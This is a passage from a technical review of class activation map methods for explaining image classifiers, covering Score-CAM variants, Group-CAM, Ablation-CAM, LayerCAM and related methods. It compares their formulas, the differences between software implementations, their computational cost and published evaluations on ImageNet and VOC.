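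*Reliable or Deceptive?* (Mitra, Sukul and colleagues, 2024) replaces the rescaling with tanh, which leaves small activations almost unchanged and levels off at 1 for large ones. The method applies tanh both to the masks and to the feature maps in the final sum. A weak channel then produces a faint mask, and a strong one can't dominate through the size of its activations alone. On 2,000 ImageNet images, Average Drop fell from 8.48% to 4.17% with ResNet-18 and from 12.75% to 7.28% with VGG-19. Some of this gain may come from larger highlighted areas. Since tanh(2) is 0.96, every location with an activation above about 2 counts almost fully, and a heatmap that leaves more of the image visible tends to have a lower Average Drop.

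The printed formula subtracts the score of the original image and has no softmax over channels. Masking usually lowers the score, so most of the weights would be negative and the final ReLU would erase most of the map. The example heatmaps are not blank, so the software probably computes something else. A workshop version, *ScoreCAM++* (2025), followed at CVPR.

### What the softmax does to the weights

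The baseline cancels in the formula for $w_k^c$. Subtracting the same number from every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the weights are the same for any baseline image, or for none. The "increase of confidence" that motivates Score-CAM therefore becomes a comparison between masked images only.

The softmax also makes every weight positive. A channel still adds to the heatmap, with a smaller weight, even if showing its region lowers the class score below that of the blank image. No channel can count against the class, which is also true of Grad-CAM++ when the feature maps have no negative values. Feature maps usually have none after a rectifier, in which case the weighted sum is never negative and the ReLU in step 6 has no effect.

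The ReLU makes more sense with the paper's formal definition of Score-CAM, which has no softmax. There the weight is $s_k$, which can be negative, and the baseline matters. The softmax appears only in the pseudocode, with a comment that it makes the weights add up to 1. Dividing by the sum would be a simpler way to do that, at least for positive weights, and would preserve the ratios between them, which the softmax changes.

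### Probabilities or logits

How much the ratios change depends on whether $f^c$ is the class probability or the logit, the score before the network's softmax over classes. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability distribution, but they call $f^c$ the logit in a pseudocode comment. They also describe the weights as "post-softmax" values, but this could mean the softmax over classes or the one over channels.

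If $f^c$ is a probability, two scores can differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. The ratio is often smaller. For example, if no masked image has a class probability above 0.1, the largest weight exceeds the smallest by at most 11%. The heatmap is then close to a plain average of the feature maps, which is the same for every class.

Logits have no such limit, and the exponential can exaggerate their differences. A gap of 7 between two logits makes one weight about 1,100 times the other, so a few channels may determine the whole map.

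The table works through three imaginary channels. Each percentage is the channel's share of the total weight.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the masked image | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Probability of the masked image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Weight from a softmax of the logits | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Weight from a softmax of the probabilities | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Weight equal to the probability | 66% | 33% | 1% |

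Channel C, whose region provides almost no evidence for the class, gets nearly a quarter of the weight in one version and practically none in the other two.

Wang and colleagues' code repository points to implementations in several libraries, which do not all compute the same thing. TorchCAM, Fernandez's PyTorch library, applies the softmax over channels to the network's raw outputs, which are logits in standard PyTorch classifiers. It subtracts the score of the unmasked image instead of the paper's blank baseline, but this makes no difference because the constant cancels in the softmax. InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, uses the class probability of each masked image directly as the weight. It has no baseline or softmax over channels, and the final ReLU is commented out in its code. This version is close to the paper's formal definition.

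The tf-keras-vis documentation recommends removing the final softmax for every method except Score-CAM, so a user who follows this advice passes probabilities to Score-CAM. In the table's example, TorchCAM's map would consist almost entirely of channel A, while channel B would supply a third of the weight in InterpretDL's map.

### The cost of masking every channel

After the first run, which produces the feature maps, Score-CAM runs the full network once for each channel, which means 512 more runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. These runs need no backward pass, and software can process the masked images in batches. Even so, *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) reports that Score-CAM took an average of 2.46 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM and 38 seconds for RISE, an older method that uses thousands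 of random masks.

Group-CAM reduces the number of masks by merging channels. It computes the Grad-CAM weights, splits the channels into 32 groups of adjacent channels, and adds up the weighted feature maps within each group. After a ReLU, it sets the lowest 70% of values in each summed map to zero to remove noise, then rescales the rest to form a mask. It fills the hidden parts of the image with a blurred copy instead of a blank, because sharp edges around the visible region can affect the network's output. The weight of each mask is the class score of the resulting image minus that of the fully blurred image, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

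This took 0.09 seconds per image, about 27 times faster than Score-CAM, but it relies on gradients again. If a channel's gradient vanishes because of saturation, the channel disappears from its group's mask, and running the network on masked images cannot restore it.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of groups. A heatmap scores higher on their measure if the class probability rises quickly as they restore the highlighted pixels to a blurred image, and falls quickly as they remove them. The combined score rose from 50.5 with one group to 53.1 with four, 54.2 with 32 and 54.6 with 256, so most of the benefit came from the first few masks. The order of channels in a convolutional layer has no particular meaning, so the groups are more or less arbitrary mixtures, yet a few large groups worked almost as well as many small ones. The experiment did not go as far as one mask per channel,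 but the results give little reason to expect a large further gain.

Other shortcuts use only some of the channels as masks. The tf-keras-vis library offers this as Faster-ScoreCAM. According to its documentation, using more channels takes longer but gives clearer maps.

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, 2022) selects the 300 channels with the largest gradients, both to improve the maps and to save time. When Chen applied Score-CAM to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, one map highlighted the tennis court along with the racket. Because every weight in the sum is positive, irrelevant regions can build up, and leaving out channels with small gradients is one way to prevent this.

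Two variants in TorchCAM instead use more computation to try to make the weights more stable. By default, SS-CAM averages the score over 35 noisy copies of each mask, and IS-CAM averages it over 10 versions of each mask at different strengths. For VGG-16, this takes 17,920 and 5,120 runs, respectively. The default settings look odd. The noise in SS-CAM has a standard deviation of 2, although the mask only ranges from 0 to 1, so the noise is larger than the mask value at most pixels. In IS-CAM, the strengths accumulate from 0.1 to 5.5, so six of the ten versions amplify the image beyond its original contrast.

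### Telling classes apart

Wang and colleagues used a photograph of a dog and a cat to test whether Score-CAM produces different maps for different classes. VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, but each map highlighted the right animal. In a similar example, they compared logits and post-softmax values as weights. Both gave a correct map for the dog, but the map for the cat covered both animals with logits and only the cat with post-softmax values.

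A likely reason is that the network responds similarly to cats and dogs. Suppose that an image showing only the dog gets a logit of 15 for "dog" and 9 for "cat", and an image showing only the cat gets 8 and 10. The two "cat" logits are nearly equal, so weights proportional to them would highlight both animals. The probability of "cat" also depends on the logits of the other classes. If classes other than "dog" and "cat" are negligible, it is 0.2% in the first image and 88% in the second.

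This advantage largely disappears if the probabilities then go through a softmax over channels, which reduces the ratio between the two weights from more than 350 to about 2.4. Clear separation of the animals therefore fits best with weights equal to the probabilities, as in InterpretDL, although a ratio of 2.4 might still be visible in a heatmap after rescaling.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), however, found in *FD-CAM* that Grad-CAM was better than Score-CAM at separating a dog from a cat in their own photograph, for which VGG-16 gave "dog" 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%. They argue that when a class has a low score, masking changes the score very little, so Score-CAM's weights carry little information about that class. Gradients can still be large for such a class.

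The explanation is only partly convincing, because Score-CAM uses the scores of masked images, and a mask that hides the dog may raise the probability of "cat" well above its value in the full photograph. If no mask does so, the problem is real for the version that applies a softmax over channels to the probabilities, since small differences between them give nearly equal weights. It is less serious for the other two versions in the table. Logits can differ widely even when all the probabilities are low, and probabilities used directly keep their ratios however small they are.

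Besides the one photograph, they tested VOC 2007 images, many of which contain several classes. The brightest point of the map fell inside a labelled box of the right class 78.5% of the time for Score-CAM and 81.2% for Grad-CAM. This modest gap may depend on which version of Score-CAM they ran, since they used existing open-source code for the methods they compared.

FD-CAM, their own method, reached 83.7% by combining scores with gradients. For each channel it finds the 5% of channels with the most similar feature maps, because switching off a single channel may change little while others still carry the same information. It then runs the network with that group switched off, and again with only that group switched on. The channel's score $s_k$ is the average of the drop in the first case and the network's output in the second. After rescaling both this score and the Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k$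 to the range from 0 to 1, FD-CAM sets the final weight to

$$w_k=\hat\alpha_k\,e^{\hat s_k}-0.5$$

where the hats mark the rescaled values. Subtracting 0.5 allows some channels to count against the class, which Score-CAM's softmax rules out. On the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, the same kind of measure that Zhang and colleagues used, FD-CAM scored 0.453 with the subtraction and 0.439 without it, while Score-CAM scored 0.436. Most of FD-CAM's lead over Score-CAM on this test thus came from allowing negative weights.

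## Ablation-CAM: weights from removing one channel at a time

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records how far the class score falls. A larger drop gives the channel a higher weight. Like Score-CAM, the method uses no gradients, but it changes activations inside the network instead of the input image. The Ablation-CAM paper presents the method mainly as a solution to saturation. Later measurements suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is the bigger problem, at least in VGG-16.

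### The slope over a channel's whole range

A gradient describes how the class score responds to a very small change in a channel. Desai and Ramaswamy instead compare the score with the channel present and the score with the channel gone, which gives the average slope over the channel's whole range. If $y$ is the class score and $y_k$ is the score after setting $A^k$ to zero, the slope is

$$\frac{y-y_k}{\lVert A^k\rVert}$$

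where $\lVert A^k\rVert$ is a norm, a single number for the overall size of the feature map.

Suppose a channel has strength $t$, and the score rises by 10 per unit of $t$ until it levels off at 5. A network can compute this with one rectifier, as $5-\mathrm{ReLU}(5-10t)$. At $t=1$ the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight, yet removing the channel lowers the score from 5 to 0. A gradient can also overstate a channel's effect. If the score is $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.9)$, the gradient at $t=1$ is 10, but removing the channel lowers the score by only 1.

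Removing a channel reveals saturation only if it moves the score out of the flat part of its curve. If other channels carry the same evidence, the score may stay there. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions such redundancy as a reason single-unit ablations are hard to interpret.

### The formula without the norm

The version that Desai and Ramaswamy actually use divides by the class score instead of the norm:

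$$w_k^c=\frac{y-y_k}{y},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

This weight is easy to interpret as the fraction of the class score lost when the channel is removed. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, describe the change as roughly setting the norm equal to the class score. However, the norm differs between channels, whereas dividing every channel's drop by the same $y$ preserves the ratios between the drops, so the weight is in effect the raw drop.

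The footprint example from Grad-CAM++ shows the difference. If each active location in its three feature maps adds 1 to the class score, the score is 21, and removing the channels one at a time lowers it by 15, 4 and 2.

| Active locations | Fraction of the score lost | Slope, norm = square root of the sum of squares | Slope, norm = sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 1 |
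| 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Ratio | 7.5 : 2 : 1 | 2.7 : 1.4 : 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |

Without the norm, the small regions fade, which is the same problem Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported in Grad-CAM. This happens even with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM would weight the three channels equally.

The raw drop also counts a channel's strength twice, because a strong channel tends to cause a large drop and the heatmap then multiplies that drop by the channel's activations. The result therefore depends on each channel's arbitrary scale, as in Score-CAM. The slope avoids this because it shrinks in the same proportion as the activations grow.

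The class score $y$ can be negative when the network assigns the class a low probability. Dividing by $y$ then changes the sign of every weight, so the channels that support the class count against it. The slope does not have this problem because its denominator is a norm, which is never negative.

### Class scores or probabilities

Ablation-CAM measures the drop in the class score rather than in the probability. A probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so removing a channel that supports "cat" can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the score for "dog". The probability also barely changes when the prediction is confident. If removing a channel lowers the class score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, a probability of 0.9999 falls only to 0.9997.

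Because Ablation-CAM uses class scores, it can also produce a map for a class to which the network assigns a very low probability. In a supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy altered a photograph so that VGG-16's probability for "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%, and Ablation-CAM still located the dog.

There is also an argument for using probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every class score changes no probability. Their paper is about gradients, but the point applies equally to removing channels. If a channel adds 3 to the score of every class, removing it doesn't affect the classification, yet Ablation-CAM gives it a positive weight.

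Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients can vanish. Ablation-CAM uses no gradients, so the reason for this exception does not apply to it. Cai says the choice is still debated, and proves that a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's map and each other class's map. The subtraction removes regions that the target class shares with the other classes.

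### The saturation demonstration

To show the effect of saturation, Desai and Ramaswamy fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007. They gave the network sigmoid outputs, so each class has an independent confidence between 0 and 1. They then chose two-class images for which the confidence was close to 1.0. In these images, Grad-CAM's map for one object also covered the other. The supplement has four more examples, including a person with a bottle and a horse with a person.

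Desai and Ramaswamy took the gradients after the sigmoid, where a confidence near 1 guarantees a tiny gradient. Grad-CAM normally uses the score before that step. Yet the sigmoid cannot explain the poor maps either way. If $z$ is the score before the sigmoid and $p$ the confidence after it, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

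The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every channel and location, so it disappears when software rescales the heatmap. The map should therefore look the same whether the gradient is taken before or after the sigmoid. The exception is when the confidence is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so the map would be blank rather than spread to the wrong object.

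Desai and Ramaswamy reply with the better argument that earlier layers can saturate too, which would affect Grad-CAM wherever it takes the score. In VGG-16, the rectifiers in the fully connected head can block the gradients of some channels but not others, which would change the shape of the map. But averaging the gradients over all locations could also produce a bad map, and the demonstration does not distinguish between the two causes.

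Fu and colleagues removed each channel in the last spatial layer of VGG-16 in turn and measured the drop in the class score before the softmax, using ImageNet validation images. They compared each drop with a gradient-based estimate, the sum over all locations of gradient times activation. Ignoring signs, the differences came to 8.5% of the total drop on average. If the gradients had vanished for channels that matter, the differences would have been close to 100%.

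That network and layer therefore showed little saturation of the kind that removing channels can detect, though others might differ. Fu and colleagues found that the estimate was sometimes far off, but this usually happened with channels whose removal hardly changed the score.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which class a map was for, using 100 VOC 2007 images with exactly two classes. They combined both kinds of map with Guided Backpropagation to add detail. Five people then chose the right class about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 70% for Ablation-CAM. This suggests that Grad-CAM's trouble with two classes is not general, but it doesn't rule out a problem when outputs are saturated, because the researchers did not select images for saturation. They used the slope with the sum of activations as the norm, so neither result directly tests the version without the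 norm.

### Gradients where the channel is inactive

Desai and Ramaswamy also observed that in VGG, the locations where a channel has large gradients are spatially unrelated to those where it is active. This seems more important than saturation. Max pooling probably contributes to the mismatch, since it can pass gradients back to inactive locations.

Grad-CAM's average therefore includes gradients from many locations where the channel's activation is zero and contributes nothing to the score. Removing the channel leaves these locations unchanged, so they don't affect Ablation-CAM's weight.

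A gradient method can ignore them as well. Fu and colleagues' own method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients in proportion to the activations:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Multiplying this weight by the channel's total activation gives exactly the gradient estimate above, which differed by 8.5% from the drops measured by removing channels. The difference was 31.3% when Grad-CAM's plain average replaced the weighted one. Both methods use the same gradients, so most of Grad-CAM's difference from the measured drops comes from how it averages them. XGrad-CAM corrects the averaging with a single backward pass.

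### Earlier experiments with removed units

Before Ablation-CAM, researchers had removed single units from networks to measure how much the networks relied on them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed whole channels from convolutional networks and measured the loss of performance over many images. Channels that responded mainly to one class were no more important than less selective ones. In networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the more selective channels even tended to matter less. A channel's activity pattern is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which is a reason to measure importance by removal.

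Morcos and colleagues also had to choose a value for removed units. They used zero, as Ablation-CAM does, because holding a unit at its average activation damaged performance more. Zero is also the natural value after a rectifier for a filter whose pattern is absent. However, the value that does the least damage may not be the one that best represents absence.

Selective channels can matter a lot for particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and 15% for "bedroom". Removing the five most important channels for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random channels had a negligible effect.

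Ablation-CAM also measures the effect of removing a unit on one class, but only in a single image. If that image contains no bed, the unit that detects beds gets little or no weight, even if the class "bedroom" depends heavily on it in other images.

### Removing a channel and masking the image

Score-CAM masks the image with a channel's activation map, so a high score means that the region where the channel is active is enough to support the class. Ablation-CAM keeps the whole image and removes only one channel. If the class score drops a lot, that channel was necessary for the original score.

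Ablation-CAM can also distinguish the two channels that Score-CAM could not, one for dog snouts and one for a pattern that counts against "dog". Removing the snout channel lowers the "dog" score and removing the other raises it, so that channel gets a negative weight. The final ReLU can therefore change the map by setting negative values to zero, whereas in Score-CAM it has no effect.

Each method also puts the network in an unusual state. A masked image has grey areas and faded edges that photographs rarely contain. Removing a channel may give the later layers a combination of activations that no image would produce, such as responses to a dog's ears, eyes and fur but none to its snout.

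Like Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which doesn't show where in the image the channel affects the score. A channel that is active on both a dog and the fence behind it highlights the fence even if only its activity on the dog affects the score.

### Cost and software

Ablation-CAM needs one extra run per channel, but each run can cover only the layers after the chosen one. Setting a feature map to zero doesn't affect earlier layers, so the software can store the feature maps once and reuse them. Score-CAM changes the input image, so it has to run the whole network each time.

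This saves a lot of computation in VGG-16, where the convolutional layers take about 15.3 billion multiplications per image and the fully connected head takes about 124 million. Running the head 512 times takes about as much computation as four runs of the full network, whereas Score-CAM needs 512 full runs. Choosing an earlier layer saves less, because more of the network comes after it.

Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image for Ablation-CAM with VGG-16, about 35 times as long as Grad-CAM's 0.021 seconds. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports about 4 seconds per ImageNet image for Score-CAM and 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM, a ratio of more than 140. The timings come from different experiments, so Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM can be compared only roughly. Eshghi and colleagues describe a faster variant, Ablation-CAM++, which groups the feature maps recursively to reduce the number of removals.

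*Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021) implements Ablation-CAM and processes many channel removals in one batch. *TorchCAM* (Fernandez, 2020) lists nine methods, including Score-CAM and LayerCAM but not Ablation-CAM.

An older version of that library's code uses the formula without the norm and saves only part of the computation it could. It stores the output of the chosen layer but still runs the image through all the earlier layers for each channel, then discards the result. This wastes no computation if the user selects the entire convolutional part of VGG-16 as one block, but the library's documentation recommends selecting only the last layer of that block. The code then recomputes almost all the convolutions for every channel and loses most of the advantage over Score-CAM.

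The same code departs from the paper when feature maps contain negative values, as they can in vision transformers. It sets the removed channel to at least 10 million below the lowest activation, rather than to zero. The resulting change in the score may reflect this extreme value more than the loss of the channel.

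## LayerCAM: a separate weight for every location

LayerCAM gives each location in a feature map its own weight, which is the gradient at that location if it is positive and zero otherwise. Grad-CAM and the other three successors multiply each feature map by a single number. With separate weights, LayerCAM can produce useful heatmaps from earlier layers, whose finer grids can follow an object's outline. These heatmaps can then be combined with the coarse one from the last layer. Gradients become noisier in earlier layers, but later tests suggest that the noise harms LayerCAM much less than using a single weight per channel harms the other methods.

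### Why a single weight fails in earlier layers

An early channel that detects edges responds to both a dog and the fence behind it, so a single weight brightens or darkens both in the heatmap. Other channels could cancel the fence only if they responded to it and not to the dog, but early filters are rarely that specific.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues measured how quickly Grad-CAM deteriorates in earlier layers in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023). They made maps from each of the five stages of VGG-16, where a stage is a group of convolutional layers with the same grid size, and used them to outline objects in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. They divided the area shared by the outlined region and the real object by the total area the two cover. The score was 25.3% for the last stage, 14.0% for the fourth and 10.1% for the first. Adding the five maps together gave 21.6%,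 worse than the last stage alone.

### The formula and a two-place example

LayerCAM computes the heatmap for one layer as

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM with positive gradients only in that it does not average over locations. Fernandez's PyTorch library and tf-keras-vis both implement this formula, so LayerCAM has none of the differences between libraries that affect Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, at least for a single layer.

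Suppose a feature map has two locations, one on the object and one on the background, and its activation is 1 at both. The gradient is +1 at the object and −0.6 at the background, so more activation at the background would lower the class score. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients into a single weight of 0.2 and highlights both locations equally. LayerCAM gives the object a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0, so it highlights only the object.

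The other methods also highlight both locations because they give the channel a positive weight. Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of 0.25. If the score is linear in the activations, removing the channel lowers the score by 0.4, so Ablation-CAM's weight is positive. Score-CAM's weight is always positive because of its softmax.

If the feature maps come from a ReLU, the outer ReLU has no effect. As in Grad-CAM++, evidence against a class then cannot cancel evidence for it.

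Separate weights make no difference when the gradient is the same at every location, as it is in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. In that layer, LayerCAM produces the CAM map without the channels that have negative weights. It has an advantage in earlier layers, and in the last convolutional layer of networks with a fully connected head.

### Combining maps from several layers

Jiang and colleagues wanted to merge coarse and fine information about an object's position into one map. A single backward pass produces the gradients for every layer, so maps from five layers take little more computation than a map from one. In VGG-16, each stage back towards the input doubles the map's height and width. The sizes below are for the last convolution of each stage, with an input of 224 × 224 pixels.

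| Stage | Channels | Grid | Pixels per location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 |
| 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 |
| 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 |
| 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 |
| 1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 |

*Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019), which combined layers of a ResNet-101 before LayerCAM existed, found that maps from low layers, which have finer grids, trace edges well but contain noisy regions. Maps from high layers are blurred but locate the object more accurately.

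Before merging, LayerCAM rescales the early maps, in which a few strong peaks can make everything else look dark. If $M$ is the map from one layer, the rescaled map is

$$\hat M=\tanh\Big(\gamma\,\frac{M}{\max M}\Big)$$

The function raises weak values and levels off near 1 for strong ones. Fernandez's code sets $\gamma$ to 2 by default, which raises a location at a tenth of the peak to about 0.20. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used $\gamma=5$, which raises the same location to 0.46. A larger $\gamma$ brings out more of the object but amplifies noise just as much. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) followed the recommendation to rescale only the first two of the five layers.

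The maps also need a common size. According to TorchCAM's *Class activation map* documentation, its fusion function enlarges them to the size of the largest one by default. LayerCAM then takes the highest value at each pixel. Other researchers have added, averaged or multiplied the maps. The table shows how the choice affects the result by comparing three rules on hypothetical pixels, each with one value from a coarse map and one from a fine map.

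| Pixel | Coarse | Fine | Maximum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object's outline | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Background noise in the fine map | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Just outside the outline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The maximum keeps fine detail at full strength, but it also keeps the noise. It can't remove the blur around the object either, because a pixel that is bright in the coarse map stays bright. A fused LayerCAM map therefore sharpens an outline by brightening the object rather than darkening its surroundings.

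### Related methods that keep negative gradients

Gradient times input, a method older than LayerCAM, also multiplies each value by its gradient, but it does so at the pixels, using the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. That gradient has passed back through every layer, and the result often looks like white noise. LayerCAM stops at a hidden layer, where it adds up dozens or hundreds of channels at each location instead of three colours. It also discards negative gradients, which gradient times input keeps.

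HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), also multiplies gradients by activations in a hidden layer and adds up the channels, but it keeps the gradients' signs. They object to Grad-CAM's averaging because it gives each channel a single weight, which can scale or invert the whole feature map but can't change the sign or relative strength of individual locations. They recommend using HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer, where they prove that its explanations are faithful for networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

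With one channel, as in the two-place example, HiResCAM and LayerCAM give the same picture once a ReLU removes negative values. They differ if we add a second channel that is active only at the background, with an activation of 1 and a gradient of +0.5. LayerCAM then gives the background 0.5, half the brightness of the object, while HiResCAM gives it −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so it stays dark. LayerCAM overstates the evidence wherever active channels have gradients of opposite signs, because it ignores the negative ones. Noise may also build up in early layers for the same reason, since random positive and negative gradients partly cancel in HiResCAM's sum but LayerCAM adds only the positive ones.

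The most similar method to LayerCAM is Zoom-CAM, which Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020) published eight months earlier. It also weights each location by its gradient and merges layers by taking the maximum. Unlike LayerCAM, it keeps negative gradients until after the sum over channels, rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1 without a tanh, and uses all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. Shi and colleagues also tried averaging the maps, but found that this smoothed them too much. Their derivation assumes that a filter applies the same weights to every input channel, which real filters don't do, so it supports the method only loosely.

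Zoom-CAM located ImageNet objects with a top-1 error of 59.1%, compared with 62.0% for Grad-CAM. The last layer gave the best result of any single layer, and combining layers helped most when the combination included the last two. The early layers therefore refine the last layer's map rather than replace it. Shi and colleagues designed the method to produce training labels and left the question of its faithfulness to future work.

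### Are the gradients too noisy?

*Relevance-CAM* raises the more basic objection that if gradients are "shattered" by the time they reach an intermediate layer, no way of combining them can give reliable weights. It instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed. A channel's weight is the total relevance over all its locations, after a correction for relevance to other classes.

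Part of the evidence comes from plots of the weights in a ResNet. In the last layer, both Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM gave high weights to only a few channels. One stage earlier, Grad-CAM's weights were noisy and much flatter. For a photograph of a fish, even Grad-CAM's highest-weighted channel missed the fish, while Relevance-CAM still picked channels that highlighted it.

The rest comes from masking tests on 2,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. In the last layer of ResNet-50, all the methods had an Average Drop between 21% and 24%. In the second of the network's four stages, Average Drop rose to 74.9% for Grad-CAM and 56.6% for Score-CAM, but only to 39.0% for Relevance-CAM.

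Score-CAM uses no gradients and still got much worse, so noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation. Englebert and colleagues likewise found that channel weights based on masking are no longer specific to the class in early layers. Relevance-CAM also gives each channel a single weight, but its result suggests that some early channels in ResNet-50 are fairly specific to one object and that a good weighting method can identify them.

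On VGG-16, by contrast, Relevance-CAM's Average Drop at the third pooling layer was 72.3%, not far below Score-CAM's 76.1%. *Relevance-CAM* concludes that the intermediate layers of VGG-16 extract class-specific features poorly. However, the tests did not include LayerCAM, so they provide little evidence about methods that use gradients without averaging them.

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) made the missing comparison on VGG-16 in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They kept the half of each image that the heatmap ranked highest, blurred the rest and measured Average Drop over 2,000 ImageNet images.

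| Layer | Grid | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 14 × 14 | 44.5% | 32.6% | 24.3% |
| Third pooling layer | 28 × 28 | 72.9% | 51.2% | 27.3% |
| Second pooling layer | 56 × 56 | 83.8% | 57.1% | 30.8% |

At the third pooling layer, confidence fell far less with LayerCAM than with the methods that use one weight per channel, even though LayerCAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM. The figures are not directly comparable with those in *Relevance-CAM*, where Grad-CAM and Score-CAM did worse at the same layer. Still, LayerCAM's lead over Score-CAM was about 24 percentage points, while Relevance-CAM's was about 4. The gradients in VGG-16 evidently keep useful information about location that averaging removes.

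That information may not come from the early layer itself. The gradient passes back through the later layers, so it can mark the region where those layers detected the dog. In Relevance-CAM, only the feature maps determine position. A Relevance-CAM map that separates a zebra from an elephant is therefore evidence that some early channels already distinguish the two, which a good LayerCAM map from the same layer doesn't show.

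The objection is partly right, because LayerCAM's Average Drop rises in layers closer to the input. Its insertion score also worsens, from 0.57 at the fourth pooling layer to 0.51 at the second. This score is higher when restoring the highlighted pixels quickly brings back the class probability. But the deletion score, for which lower is better, improves from 0.100 to 0.085. One possible reason is that removing scattered pixels damages an image quickly even if those pixels could not support the class on their own.

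Li and colleagues' work on speech shows both the noise and the useful information in first-stage LayerCAM maps. They treated spectrograms as images and joined recordings so that a target speaker's voice came between two passages by someone else. Without masking, the network identified the target in 15.4% of cases. Masking the spectrogram with the first-stage map reduced this to 4.2%, while the second-stage map raised it to 35.2%. Averaging the maps from all four stages gave 44.6%, compared with 28.7% when the first stage was left out, so the first-stage map improved the combination even though it was harmful alone. With Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM, the combined maps gave only 16.1%.

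Dong and colleagues argue that one weight per channel can work in early layers if the method first removes weak gradients. They set negative gradients and the smallest 20% of the positive ones to zero, averaged the rest and added up the maps from all five stages. This raised Grad-CAM's overlap score on the VOC photographs to 28.3%, though LayerCAM still scored higher. On images of surface defects in industrial products, their version beat LayerCAM. Their change can improve the choice of channels, but it can't separate places within a channel. In the two-place example, the weight becomes 0.5 and both places still appear in the map.

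### Later multi-layer methods

Several later methods keep LayerCAM's idea of using every stage but rely on the last layer to locate the object. Wei (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argues that ordinary fusion loses early features in background noise, and multiplies early and late feature maps instead. A pixel then stays bright only if it is bright in both maps, as in the table of fusion rules.

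Poly-CAM multiplies maps too, and uses no gradients. It starts with the map from the last layer and works back towards the input one stage at a time:

$$P_l=N\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)\Big)\odot U(P_{l+1})$$

Here $P_{l+1}$ is the map from the next deeper stage, $U$ enlarges it, and $A^k$ are the feature maps of stage $l$. The function $N$ divides each value by the average of its block, where a block is the area that one location covers in the deeper stage. If the four values in a block are 3, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 1 and they stay the same. A brightness of 0.5 from the deeper map then becomes 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which still average 0.5. The early layer redistributes brightness within a block but hardly changes its total. A single weight per channel does less harm here, because an edge filter can't brighten a fence that is dark in the deeper map.

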